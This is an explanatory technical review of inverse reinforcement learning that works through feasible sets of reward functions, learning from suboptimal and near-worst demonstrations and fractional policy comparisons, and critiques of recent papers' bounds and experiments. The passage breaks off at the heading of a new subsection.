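# Learning a reward function from suboptimal demonstrations and relative comparisons of policies

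## What does behaviour tell us about a reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent is trying to achieve from how it behaves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which gives a number for how good each action is in each state, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm instead starts with recorded behaviour, such as that of an expert driver or a helicopter controller, and looks for a reward function that explains it. A planner can then use that reward function to work out new behaviour on a different road. Copying the recorded behaviour would be easier, but the copy may be useless there.

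Behaviour leaves the reward function badly underdetermined. Infinitely many reward functions fit even a complete record of a perfect expert, and most experts are not perfect. Extra feedback can narrow the choice: demonstrations that are close to optimal, demonstrations that are close to the worst possible, and statements that one policy earns a certain fraction of what another earns. Near-optimal demonstrations have been studied elsewhere. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes the other two in a short appendix. The appendix contains an inequality for each and a remark that the paper's algorithm and its guarantees extend to such cases, but no separate proof or experiment, so much of what can be said about these two types has to be worked out from the definitions.

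### Policies, returns and occupancy measures

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It has a finite set of states $s$, a finite set of actions $a$, a starting state, a horizon of $H$ steps and a transition model $p$. The transition model gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, regardless of earlier ones (the Markov property). The reward function $r$ assigns a number $r_h(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its return $J^\pi(r)$ is the expected total reward from the starting state.

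One more object makes the rest easy. The occupancy measure $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. At each step these probabilities add up to one. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected reward at a given step is just each possible reward weighted by its probability, so

$$J^\pi(r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big] = \sum_{h,s,a} d^\pi_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) = \langle d^\pi, r\rangle .$$

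Suppose a robot crosses a corridor worth 0.2, then enters a room worth 1 with probability 0.75 or a room worth 0 with probability 0.25. Its expected return is 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.95.

The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so for a fixed policy the return is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and averaging two reward functions averages their returns. The difference in return between two policies, $\langle d^{\pi^1} - d^{\pi^2}, r\rangle$, is also linear in the reward. The best achievable return, $J^*(r) = \max_\pi J^\pi(r)$, need not be linear, because the policy that attains the maximum can change with the reward. It is still convex in the reward, which will be important later. The suboptimality gap of a policy, $J^*(r) - J^\pi(r)$, is how far its return falls below this maximum.

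Since returns depend on occupancy, preferences can't be inferred from choices without also knowing the environment. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) illustrates this with an agent choosing among four paths on the advice of an expert. The expert might prefer treasure to a carrot and still recommend a path that does not lead to the treasure, because the treasure is very hard to reach. An observer who ignored this difficulty would wrongly conclude that the expert prefers the carrot.

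### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

If every action in every state earns the same reward $c$, then every policy has return $cH$ over $H$ steps. Every policy is therefore optimal, including the expert's, so no number of demonstrations can rule out a constant reward.

A large set of reward functions makes any observed policy optimal, a difficulty that Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) calls "degeneracy". *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and credits Russell with pointing out in 1998 that the reinforcement-learning version has no unique answer. Ng and Russell, whose paper gave the field its first algorithms, characterised the set of possible rewards and then chose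 one by rule of thumb, preferring a reward that separates the expert's policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a second rule, which adds a penalty that pushes most of the rewards to zero, on the view that a simple explanation is better. Both are sensible ways to choose among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well, but neither provides evidence about what the expert wanted.

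An expert who always takes the best action never reveals how close the second-best one was. An expert who takes every action with some probability, and better actions more often, reveals more, but the reward function remains ambiguous. Cao and colleagues analyse a version of this case in which the agent gains a bonus for randomness. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward function consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one per state, even if the observer knows the policy exactly. This freedom amounts to moving reward between earlier and later steps, which is closely related to potential shaping.

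Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is for. If the aim is to imitate the expert in the same environment, almost any reward that picks out the expert's policy is enough, and Lazzati and Metelli note that much of the best-known work ignored the ambiguity for that reason. It matters when someone uses the reward in a new environment, or wants to know how strongly a person prefers one policy to another.

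### From one reward to the feasible set

For two decades, researchers normally picked one of the reward functions that could explain the expert's behaviour. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) instead studied the feasible set, which contains all the reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal, and postponed the choice among them. One advantage was that they could analyse errors in estimating the expert's policy or the environment without tying the result to a particular rule for choosing a reward.

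They also wrote the set out explicitly, for problems with an infinite horizon in which a discount factor $\gamma$ below one shrinks later rewards. A reward is feasible exactly when there are some non-negative numbers $\zeta(s,a)$ and some function of the state $V(s)$ for which

$$r(s,a) = -\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{the expert never plays } a \text{ in } s\} + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

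The first term penalises the actions the expert avoids. The penalty can be any size, including zero, because watching an expert take one action doesn't show how much worse the others are. The terms in $V$ express the same shaping freedom as before. Lindner and colleagues extended both this description and an older one by Ng and Russell to finite horizons.

The 2021 definition requires the expert to act optimally in every state, even in states the expert never reaches. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) drops this requirement because a fixed dataset can't contain the expert's choices in states the expert never reached. It requires only that the expert's policy $\pi^E$ achieve the best return, measured from the start, so that $J^{\pi^E}(r) = J^*(r)$. The resulting set of reward functions is at least as large as the old one. The new definition also extends naturally to imperfect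 demonstrators, because the equation between returns can be loosened by a stated amount. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) does this by requiring the suboptimality gap to fall in a known interval from $L$ to $U$.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, observed that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces. *Reward Compatibility* proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can do so efficiently, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. So for now, the theory of feasible sets applies mostly to problems small enough that their states can be listed.

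### Feedback as constraints

Nothing in the idea of a feasible set requires the evidence to be a demonstration. In Lazzati and Metelli's scheme a piece of feedback $f$ is any statement one can translate into the form "the true reward lies in the set $\mathcal{R}_f$". "This policy is optimal" is one such statement, and "this trajectory is at least as good as that one" is another. They even allow "the reward for this action in this state is 80% of the total along that trajectory". Several pieces of feedback combine by intersection:

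$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}} = \bigcap_i \mathcal{R}_{f_i}.$$

The candidate reward functions are those consistent with every statement. Adding a true statement can shrink this set or leave it unchanged but never removes the true reward, though a false statement may well remove it.

Lazzati and Metelli also introduced the policy comparison, a statement about how the returns of two policies relate. The person making the comparison need not have carried out either policy. In their example, one person watches videos of two others driving and judges who drives better, and the learner uses this judgement to infer the observer's reward. Someone who cannot drive can therefore still supply information about good driving.

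In these terms, the three kinds of extra feedback come out as follows, with $t$ for the tolerance and $\alpha$ for the fraction.

| Feedback | In words | Condition on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal demonstration | The policy's return is within $t$ of the best possible | $J^\pi(r) \ge J^*(r) - t$ |
| Near-worst-case demonstration | The policy's return is within $t$ of the lowest possible | $J^\pi(r) \le \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(r) + t$ |
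| Fractional comparison | The first policy earns at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the second's return | $J^{\pi^1}(r) \ge \alpha\, J^{\pi^2}(r)$ |

Setting $t = 0$ in the first row gives the perfect expert, and setting $\alpha = 1$ in the last row gives an ordinary comparison. The appendix covers only the "at least" form, for fractions above 0 and up to 1. Replacing the inequality sign with $\le$ or $=$ gives the "at most" and "exactly" forms. The tolerance is an amount of reward, so it must be rescaled whenever the rewards are, while the fraction is a pure number and stays the same.

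### Three routes, and why rewards need bounds

A small invented example illustrates most of these statements. A robot makes a single choice among three routes, A, B and C. There is one state and one step, so a policy is three probabilities, and "always take A" has the occupancy measure (1, 0, 0). The return of each route is its reward, $r_A$, $r_B$ or $r_C$. The true values, which are hidden from the learner, are 1, 0.6 and 0.1, so a policy's expected return can range from 0.1 to 1. The learner's task is to estimate how much better one route is than another, and the true difference between A and B is 0.4.

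Suppose the learner is told that A is optimal and that rewards can be any numbers. The true values (1, 0.6, 0.1) fit, but so do (10, 6, 1) and (1000, 600, 100), and the difference between A and B is 0.4, 4 and 400 respectively. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number never changes which policy is best, so the difference has no upper limit, and neither does the error of any guess. A limit on the size of rewards has to come from outside the demonstrations.

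Sources differ in whether and how they bound the reward. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) repair Ng and Russell's method by capping the reward. Lindner and colleagues use a range from 0 to a maximum $R_{\max}$, and *Reward Compatibility* uses −1 to 1. *Offline Inverse RL* leaves rewards unbounded, which requires a specially built measure of distance between sets of rewards. Lazzati and Metelli restrict each reward to between 0 and 1, so every return lies between 0 and $H$ and the tolerance has a definite meaning. For instance, a tolerance of $H$ excludes no reward functions, because every demonstration's return is within $H$ of the best.

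Another possibility is to require non-negative rewards that sum to one. For the robot this turns the true values into roughly 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06, and it fixes the scale completely. The range from 0 to 1 does not do that. It stops rewards from growing, but it lets them shrink, so that (0.1, 0.06, 0.01) remains a candidate, and under that candidate even route C is within 0.09 of the best. A sum of one excludes this reward along with the all-zero one. (The constant reward survives, as a third for each route.)

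The sum rule also has drawbacks. If A is worth 1, then B and C must be worth nothing, although nobody has said that about the robot's task. In a bigger problem, the single unit of reward is divided among every state, action and time step, so any reward assigned to a state that no policy visits leaves less for the others. A person who says "within 0.1 of the best" also has some scale in mind, and converting that tolerance to the new scale means dividing it by the sum of the true rewards, here 1.7, which the learner does not know. Using the range from 0 to 1 instead makes fewer hidden assumptions but leaves a larger feasible set.

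Fractional comparisons also require agreement on what counts as zero. Stretching the range 0 to 1 onto −1 to 1 turns the true values into 1, 0.2 and −0.8. The order of the routes stays the same and every difference doubles, so doubling the tolerances compensates for the change. But B's value falls from 60% of A's to 20%.

Each route's reward is between 0 and 1, so before any feedback the candidate reward functions fill a cube with one axis per route. The difference in reward between any two routes can be anything from −1 to 1. For example, A's reward minus B's is −1 when A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, and 1 when those values are swapped.

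Now suppose the learner is told that A is exactly optimal. This keeps the third of the cube in which $r_A$ is the largest of the three rewards, so $r_A - r_B$ must lie between 0 and 1. Adding a second statement, that B is at least as good as C, halves the remaining region to a sixth of the cube. Yet $r_A - r_B$ can still be anything from 0 to 1, because (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) satisfy both statements. A perfect demonstration and a correct comparison have therefore established that A is no worse than B, but not how much better it is.

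## What can be learned from demonstrators who are only nearly optimal?

A demonstrated policy $\pi$ is near-optimal with tolerance $t$ if $J^*(r) - J^\pi(r) \le t$. Since $J^*(r)$ is the maximum over all policies, this means that no alternative policy $\pi'$ has a return more than $t$ above that of $\pi$, or $\langle d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi}, r\rangle \le t$ for every $\pi'$. Lazzati and Metelli allow any tolerance from 0 to $H$ and apply the condition only to the return from the starting state.

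In the robot example, suppose someone demonstrates route A and adds that it is within 0.1 of the best. Neither B nor C can then be worth more than 0.1 above A, so $r_A - r_B$, which could have been anything from −1 to 1, must lie between −0.1 and 1. Raising the tolerance only ever readmits reward functions:

| Tolerance for A | Possible values of $r_A - r_B$ | Share of the cube that remains |
|---|---|---|
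| 0 | 0 to 1 | 33% |
| 0.1 | −0.1 to 1 | 43% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 79% |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | 100% |

(If A is worth $x$, then B and C can each be worth anything up to $x+t$ or 1, whichever is smaller, so the share is $\int_0^1 \min(1, x+t)^2\,dx = t + (1-t^3)/3$.)

The upper limit on $r_A - r_B$ stays at 1 throughout, because a demonstration of A shows only that no route is much better than A, and every other route could still be worthless. No demonstration of the best route can lower this limit, but a demonstration of a mediocre route like B can if it comes with a true bound. B is 0.4 below the best route, so a person could demonstrate B and truthfully say that it is within 0.4 of the best. That caps $r_A - r_B$ at 0.4 and, together with the demonstration of A, leaves the interval from −0.1 to 0.4.

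### An optimal expert with imperfect companions

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this effect in general. Their learner observes one optimal expert and several imperfect ones. For each imperfect expert $i$, the learner also knows a bound $t_i$ on how far that expert's return falls short of the optimum. The horizon is infinite and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor $\gamma$ the return can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

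The explicit description of the feasible set by Metelli and colleagues, with its shaping terms in $V$ and its penalties $\zeta(s,a)$ on the actions the optimal expert avoids, makes the effect easy to see. The penalty is what an agent loses by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. Now follow imperfect expert $i$ from some state $s'$ and add up the discounted rewards. The shaping terms cancel from one step to the next until only $V(s')$ is left, and this is the optimal return from $s'$. Everything else is penalties, one for each time expert $i$ does something the optimal expert never does. The shortfall of expert $i$ is therefore exactly the expected discounted sum of these penalties, and the bound becomes

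$$\sum_{s} n^i_{s'}(s) \sum_{a \text{ avoided}} \pi_i(a|s)\, \zeta(s,a) \;\le\; t_i ,$$

where $n^i_{s'}(s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits that expert $i$ makes to $s$ after starting from $s'$.

No term in the sum is negative, so each one must be at most $t_i$ by itself:

$$\zeta(s,a) \le \frac{t_i}{n^i_{s'}(s)\,\pi_i(a|s)} .$$

With only the optimal expert, the penalty for an avoided action could be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. If a companion always takes the avoided action $a$ in state $s$, then counting from $s$ gives at least one visit, so the penalty is at most the companion's tolerance $t_i$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $t_i = 0.5$, the upper bound drops from 10 to 0.5. If the companion stays in $s$ and repeats the action forever, the discounted number of visits is 10 and the bound drops to $0.5/10 = 0.05$.

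A companion limits the penalties only on actions that it takes and the optimal expert avoids. A companion who copies the optimal expert therefore adds nothing, and neither does one whose suboptimality bound is $1/(1-\gamma)$ or more. Useful companions behave differently from the optimal expert but do nearly as well. Poiani and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose possible rewards form a unit square. The optimal expert's choice rules out half of the square. A companion who takes the other action, with a suboptimality bound of 0.5, also rules out the corner where the rewards differ by more than 0.5, which leaves three eighths of the square.

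#### A bound at every state

Poiani and colleagues use a stronger bound than Lazzati and Metelli, requiring the companion to be within $t_i$ of optimal from every state, including states it rarely or never reaches. Suppose a companion enters a side room on one run in a hundred and takes an avoided action there once, with penalty $\zeta$. If the bound is 0.1 and applies only to the return from the start, then $0.01 \times \zeta \le 0.1$, so the penalty can be as large as 10 and the learner learns nothing about that room from the demonstration. If the bound applies at every state, the penalty is at most 0.1.

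The every-state bound is harder to justify, though. Someone who watches many complete runs can estimate how well a driver does on average, but that average doesn't show that the driver does well in every situation, including ones that never came up. The ceilings above therefore apply to start-only feedback only if $s'$ is fixed at the starting state, which makes them weak in states the companion rarely visits.

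Poiani and colleagues describe three ways a learner might get such a bound without knowing the reward. If the companion is optimal for the same reward but learned in a slightly different environment, the shortfall is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest difference between the two transition models, measured as a sum of absolute differences in probability. This bound is correct but very loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the multiplier is 180, so the bound exceeds the largest possible return of 10 unless the models differ by less than about 0.056. A similar formula applies if the companion discounts the future at a different rate.

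The third formula is for a companion whose action probabilities differ from the optimal expert's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total at each state. The published bound is $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is too small. For example, an agent in a state worth 1 per step can either stay or move permanently to a worthless state. The optimal expert always stays, and the companion leaves with probability 0.01 at each step, so $\varepsilon = 0.02$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal return is 10 and the companion's is $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.99) \approx 9.17$. The shortfall is about 0.83, but the published bound is only 0.2. The proof does not account for different actions leading to different next states. Doing so gives the bound $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$, which equals 1 here.

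The same analysis also covers companions who are *at least* a given amount worse than optimal. The inequality then reverses and bounds the penalties from below, so the most informative companions are the very bad ones. If the learner knows that a deterministic companion's shortfall is *exactly* $t_i$ at every state, each penalty on an action the companion takes is fixed at $t_i(1-\gamma)$. But this would be a strange thing to know, because if the companion makes the same choice as the optimal expert in even one state, the condition in that state becomes $0 = t_i(1-\gamma)$, which no reward function satisfies.

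#### The price in data

In practice the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities and the experts' policies from samples. Poiani and colleagues suppose that the learner can query any state and action, and in return sees a sampled next state and one sampled action from each expert. The aim is an estimated feasible set that is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The distance between two sets is the furthest that any reward in either set lies from its nearest neighbour in the other.) With $S$ states and $A$ actions, in the worst case any algorithm needs at least on the order of

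$$\frac{SA\,(S + \log(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^2}$$

queries, and that is already the cost with a single optimal expert. Companions can add to it. Let $\pi_{\min}$ be the smallest positive probability with which a companion takes any action, and let $q = \max_i t_i/\pi_{\min}$. When $q < 1$, there are also problems that need on the order of $q^2 S\log(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2\pi_{\min})$ queries. An algorithm that simply samples every state and action equally often matches these lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, when no $t_i$ exceeds $\pi_{\min}$. For larger tolerances there is a gap between the known upper and lower bounds.

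The dependence on $\pi_{\min}$ comes from the ceiling $t_i/\pi_i(a|s)$. If a companion takes an action 1% of the time, it takes about a hundred observations to see the action once, and a small error in the estimated probability changes the ceiling a lot. So companions shrink the set but never make it easier to estimate. The learner can always avoid this difficulty by ignoring the companions and keeping the larger set.

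The paper's small experiment uses a forest-management problem with 10 states, 2 actions and $\gamma = 0.9$. The companions are the intermediate policies from policy iteration, which improves a policy in rounds. Many of the ceilings fell well below 10, and ceilings estimated from samples over 20 runs were almost identical to the exact ones. However, Poiani and colleagues computed each tolerance from the true reward, so the bounds were as tight as they could be while still being correct.

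### When no demonstrator is optimal

Often no demonstrator is known to be optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, take $K$ demonstrators, each with a stated tolerance $t_k$, and intersect the resulting sets of rewards. Like Lazzati and Metelli, they apply each bound only to the return from the start. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, and average the discounted return over time, so returns lie between 0 and 1.

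Write $g(r,\pi)$ for the suboptimality gap of $\pi$ under $r$. A new demonstrator with policy $\pi'$ and tolerance $t'$ shrinks the current set $\mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}}$ exactly when

$$t' < \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}}} g(r, \pi') .$$

The new statement removes exactly the reward functions that put the new demonstrator further than $t'$ from the best, so it shrinks the set if and only if at least one of those has survived. For the robot, suppose A is within 0.1 of the best and B within 0.5, and a third demonstrator flips a fair coin between the two. The third demonstrator's gap is the average of the gaps of A and B, so the tolerances for A and B already limit it to 0.3. It equals 0.3 when the rewards are (0.9, 0.5, 1). A tolerance of 0.3 or more for the third demonstrator therefore adds nothing, and any smaller one shrinks the set.

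The exact condition requires a search over all the surviving reward functions, so Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Let $Z$ be the set of state-action pairs that at least one earlier demonstrator visits, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the newcomer's discounted time spent outside $Z$. The set shrinks whenever

$$t' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|} .$$

To see why, consider the reward function that assigns $1/|Z|$ to every pair in $Z$ and 0 to all others. Every earlier demonstrator stays inside $Z$ and is exactly optimal under this reward function, so the function is in the current set. The new demonstrator falls short of optimal by $\alpha/|Z|$. If the stated tolerance is smaller than that, the new statement removes this reward function from the set.

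The division by $|Z|$ makes the condition very demanding. Since $\alpha$ is at most 1, a tolerance of 0.1 can satisfy it only if the earlier demonstrators visited fewer than ten state-action pairs between them. The division comes from the sum-to-one rule. If each reward can instead be anything from 0 to 1, the same argument works with a reward of 1 on every pair in $Z$, and the condition becomes $t' < \alpha$.

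### How much do the demonstrators jointly reveal?

A set can shrink without becoming useful. To measure how close the demonstrators come to replacing an optimal one, Kim and colleagues take the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ and ask how bad it could look under some surviving reward function:

$$G = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_{\mathcal{F}}} g(r, \pi^*) .$$

If $G = 0$, the true optimal policy is optimal under every surviving reward, as if the learner had seen a perfect demonstration. The learner would still face all the ambiguity that perfect demonstrations leave, including the possibility that the reward is constant. Two theorems bound $G$, both assuming that the stated tolerances are correct.

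#### Closeness to the optimal behaviour

The first theorem applies when the demonstrators, or some weighted mixture of them, behave nearly optimally. Mix the occupancy measures with any weights to get $d$, and mix the tolerances with the same weights to get $t$. Then

$$G \le \lVert d - d^{\pi^*} \rVert_1 + t ,$$

where the first term adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. The proof has two steps. The gap is linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture's gap is the weighted average of the demonstrators' gaps and is at most $t$. Moving from $d$ to $d^{\pi^*}$ then changes the return by at most the difference between the two measures, because no single reward is larger than 1.

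Suppose the robot's only demonstrator takes A nine times in ten and B the rest of the time, with a tolerance of 0.1. Its occupancy measure, (0.9, 0.1, 0), differs by 0.2 in total from that of always taking A, (1, 0, 0), so the theorem gives $G \le 0.3$. The exact answer is smaller because 0.9 times A's gap plus 0.1 times B's gap must be at most 0.1, which limits A's gap to $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$.

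This theorem is reassuring but unsurprising. The occupancy measure of a deterministic optimal policy is at a corner of the set of possible occupancy measures, and a mixture can come very near a corner only if one of its components does. So the bound is small only if some demonstrator was already close to optimal.

#### Coverage without closeness

The second theorem is more ambitious. Kim and colleagues present it as a guarantee that needs enough coverage but no near-optimal demonstrator. Take any bad reward function $\tilde r$, meaning one under which the optimal policy's gap exceeds some number $\delta$. Suppose that for each such $\tilde r$ there is a demonstrator $k$ and a good reference reward $r'$, under which $\pi^*$ is optimal, such that

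- under $r'$, demonstrator $k$ has nearly used up the tolerance, with a gap between $t_k - \delta$ and $t_k$;
- moving from $r'$ to $\tilde r$ favours the optimal policy over demonstrator $k$, so that $\langle d^{\pi^*} - d^{\pi_k},\, \tilde r - r' \rangle > 0$.

Then $G \le \delta$. The proof splits the demonstrator's gap under the bad reward into three parts:

$$g(\tilde r, \pi_k) = g(\tilde r, \pi^*) + \langle d^{\pi^*} - d^{\pi_k},\, \tilde r - r'\rangle + g(r', \pi_k) .$$

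The first part is more than $\delta$, the second is positive and the third is at least $t_k - \delta$. Their sum exceeds $t_k$, so $\tilde r$ violates demonstrator $k$'s bound and can't be in the set.

The logic is sound, but the condition is much harder to meet than it looks. Let $\tilde r$ reward only one state-action pair, which the optimal policy never visits. Under $\tilde r$ the optimal policy receives zero reward and demonstrator $k$ receives at least zero, so $\langle d^{\pi^*} - d^{\pi_k}, \tilde r\rangle$ is at most zero. Under $r'$ the optimal policy is at least as good as the demonstrator, so subtracting $\langle d^{\pi^*} - d^{\pi_k}, r'\rangle$ cannot raise the total. The second requirement therefore fails for every demonstrator and every reference reward. The condition can hold only if $\delta$ is so large that $\tilde r$ no longer counts as bad, which means at least the largest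 share of time that any policy could spend on that pair. For the robot this share is 1, because it could always take B, and a bound of 1 is uninformative.

No amount of coverage can reduce $G$ below the smallest stated tolerance, except in problems where no reward function could make the optimal policy fall that far short. Suppose every tolerance is at least 0.1. Then any reward function under which all policies earn within 0.1 of one another satisfies every statement, whichever policy it ranks first. One such function gives a small reward for something the optimal policy never does, and ranks the optimal policy last. Kim and colleagues do not mention this lower bound, though it is consistent with their first theorem, in which the tolerance appears as a separate term.

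Coverage can still help a great deal. Suppose a robot meets two junctions in succession and goes left or right at each, with a reward between 0 and 1 for each choice. Going left both times is best. One demonstrator goes left and then right, another goes right and then left, and each is within 0.1 of the best total. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the advantage of left over right at the two junctions. The two statements are

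$$\max(-x_1, 0) + \max(x_2, 0) \le 0.1, \qquad \max(x_1, 0) + \max(-x_2, 0) \le 0.1 .$$

With the first demonstrator alone, $x_1$ could be −0.1 and $x_2$ could be −1, so going left twice could fall 1.1 short of the best. With both demonstrators, both advantages must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and the largest possible shortfall drops to 0.2. Neither demonstrator behaves much like the optimal policy, and the first theorem gives a useless bound of 2.1, since the total reward cannot exceed 2. The second theorem's condition also fails, but its conclusion that complementary specialists can rule out bad rewards still holds here.

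The guarantee, however, comes mostly from the tolerances. Each demonstrator gets one junction wrong and loses no more than 0.1 by doing so, so both statements can be true only if neither junction matters much. The guarantee also weakens as the specialists become narrower. With twenty junctions and twenty demonstrators who each get only one right, a tolerance of 0.1 each allows every advantage to be −0.1, and the optimal policy could then fall short by 2.

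### Where a likelihood method goes wrong

The usual way to learn from imperfect people is to model their mistakes. Maximum-entropy methods assume that a person chooses better actions more often, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of the action. The inverse temperature, $\beta$, is large for reliable people and small for erratic ones. These methods then search for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most likely.

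Kim and colleagues construct a case with one state and two actions in which this fails badly. In the robot example, suppose that A and B are the only routes and A is better. One good demonstrator takes A with probability 0.9 and has a tolerance of 0.1, while $m$ bad demonstrators always take B and each have a tolerance of 1. As before, the good demonstrator's bound ensures that B is at most 0.11 better than A. Every reward function satisfies the bad demonstrators' bounds, so they add no information, however many there are.

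The likelihood method counts every one of them. Let $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, so that the model's probability of choosing A is $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. If $\beta = 1$ for everyone, the log-likelihood is

$$0.9\log\sigma(\Delta) + 0.1\log\sigma(-\Delta) + m\log\sigma(-\Delta) .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.9/(1+m)$, the overall fraction of choices that went to A. With one bad demonstrator, this fraction is 0.45 and the estimate already has the wrong sign, at $\Delta \approx -0.20$. With two, the estimate is about −0.85. With three, it reaches −1, the lowest value allowed, which gives B the highest possible reward and A the lowest.

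Giving the bad demonstrators a smaller $\beta$ only means that it takes more of them to produce the same error. If the good one has $\beta = 10$ and the bad ones have $\beta = 0.1$, the inequality in the proof shows that 204 bad demonstrators are enough to push the estimate to −0.5 or below. In general, for any fixed positive inverse temperatures and any error below 1, enough bad demonstrators will produce that error. The argument applies to methods that fix the inverse temperatures in advance, but not directly to methods that estimate each person's reliability along with the reward.

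A second example in the paper concerns ranking methods, which learn from statements that one demonstration is better than another. The learned reward goes entirely to the second-best of three actions because that action appears in more of the winning demonstrations. This result depends on requiring the rewards to sum to one. If each reward can be anything from 0 to 1, the same likelihood is highest at (1, 1, 0), and the truly best action ties for first place. The maximum-entropy example does not depend on the reward scale in this way.

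### What the experiments found

The main test is a 20 by 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry an agent from one cell to another. An expert who knows all the portals can use them as shortcuts, while a demonstrator who doesn't know a portal walks as if it weren't there. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 runs of 40 steps from each demonstrator, repeated the test on 20 random maps, and compared their method with the maximum-entropy method. The score is the gap of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

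| Demonstrators | Method | Mean gap with 1 demonstrator | Mean gap with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the first setting, the twentieth demonstrator is optimal, so one would hope for a small gap. The second setting is more interesting because the demonstrators don't get better and only the coverage grows. Maximum entropy hardly improves there, while the constraint method removes most of the gap.

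These figures describe the one reward function the method picks from the feasible set, while the theorems concern the worst one in the set. Every tolerance was 0.1, and in this grid an agent could stand in an ordinary cell and try to enter a non-existent portal forever, which the optimal policy never does. By the argument about the floor, the set therefore contained reward functions under which the optimal policy falls about 0.1 short. Gaps of 0.002 and 0.043 are possible because the method selects the reward that puts the average demonstrator furthest above a poor baseline policy. Kim and colleagues attribute the second result to their coverage theorem, but its condition cannot hold at such small values of $\delta$. They also don't test the selection rule without the constraints, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

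A low score alone doesn't show that a reward function is informative, because a constant reward would score a perfect zero. The selection rule does avoid constant rewards when the demonstrators differ from the baseline. High scores are easier to interpret, and the maximum-entropy reward's gap of 0.550 means that it strongly favours the wrong behaviour.

The second experiment uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic questions that require a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five artificial demonstrators can name only one tool and writes "unknown" in place of the other four. After training on 2,000 tasks, the model scores two answers to each of 200 new questions, one fully correct and one with a single wrong tool name. The win rate is the share of questions on which the correct answer scores higher. Averaged over different numbers of demonstrators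 and 10 runs, the win rate was 0.702 for the constraint method and 0.323 for maximum entropy, which is worse than guessing. The constraint method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five.

The comparison somewhat favors the constraint method, which also receives a baseline answer in which every tool name is "unknown". Its objective rewards whatever the demonstrators do more often than the baseline. The placeholders appear in both the demonstrations and the baseline, so they largely cancel and leave the correct tool calls. Maximum entropy must fit demonstrations that consist mostly of placeholders without such a baseline, so this extra information probably accounts for part of the difference.

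Both experiments use a tolerance of 0.1 and an inverse temperature of 1.0 for every demonstrator, whether it knows one portal or all twenty. Kim and colleagues do not report results for other values or how far each demonstrator actually was from optimal. A better temperature might have helped the maximum-entropy method, especially in the first grid setting, where the demonstrators differ widely in skill. The tolerance served as a setting for how strict the constraints should be, so the experiments do not test the effect of supplying a bound known to be true.

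## What does a demonstration of nearly the worst behaviour add?

A person who cannot show a robot the best route may still be able to show it a terrible one. Lazzati and Metelli require the return of such a demonstration to be within $t$ of the lowest possible:

$$J^{\pi}(r) \le \min_{\pi'} J^{\pi'}(r) + t .$$

Equivalently, no policy $\pi'$ has a return more than $t$ below that of $\pi$, that is, $\langle d^{\pi} - d^{\pi'}, r\rangle \le t$ for every $\pi'$. Swapping the two occupancy measures gives the condition for a near-optimal demonstration.

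### The mirror property

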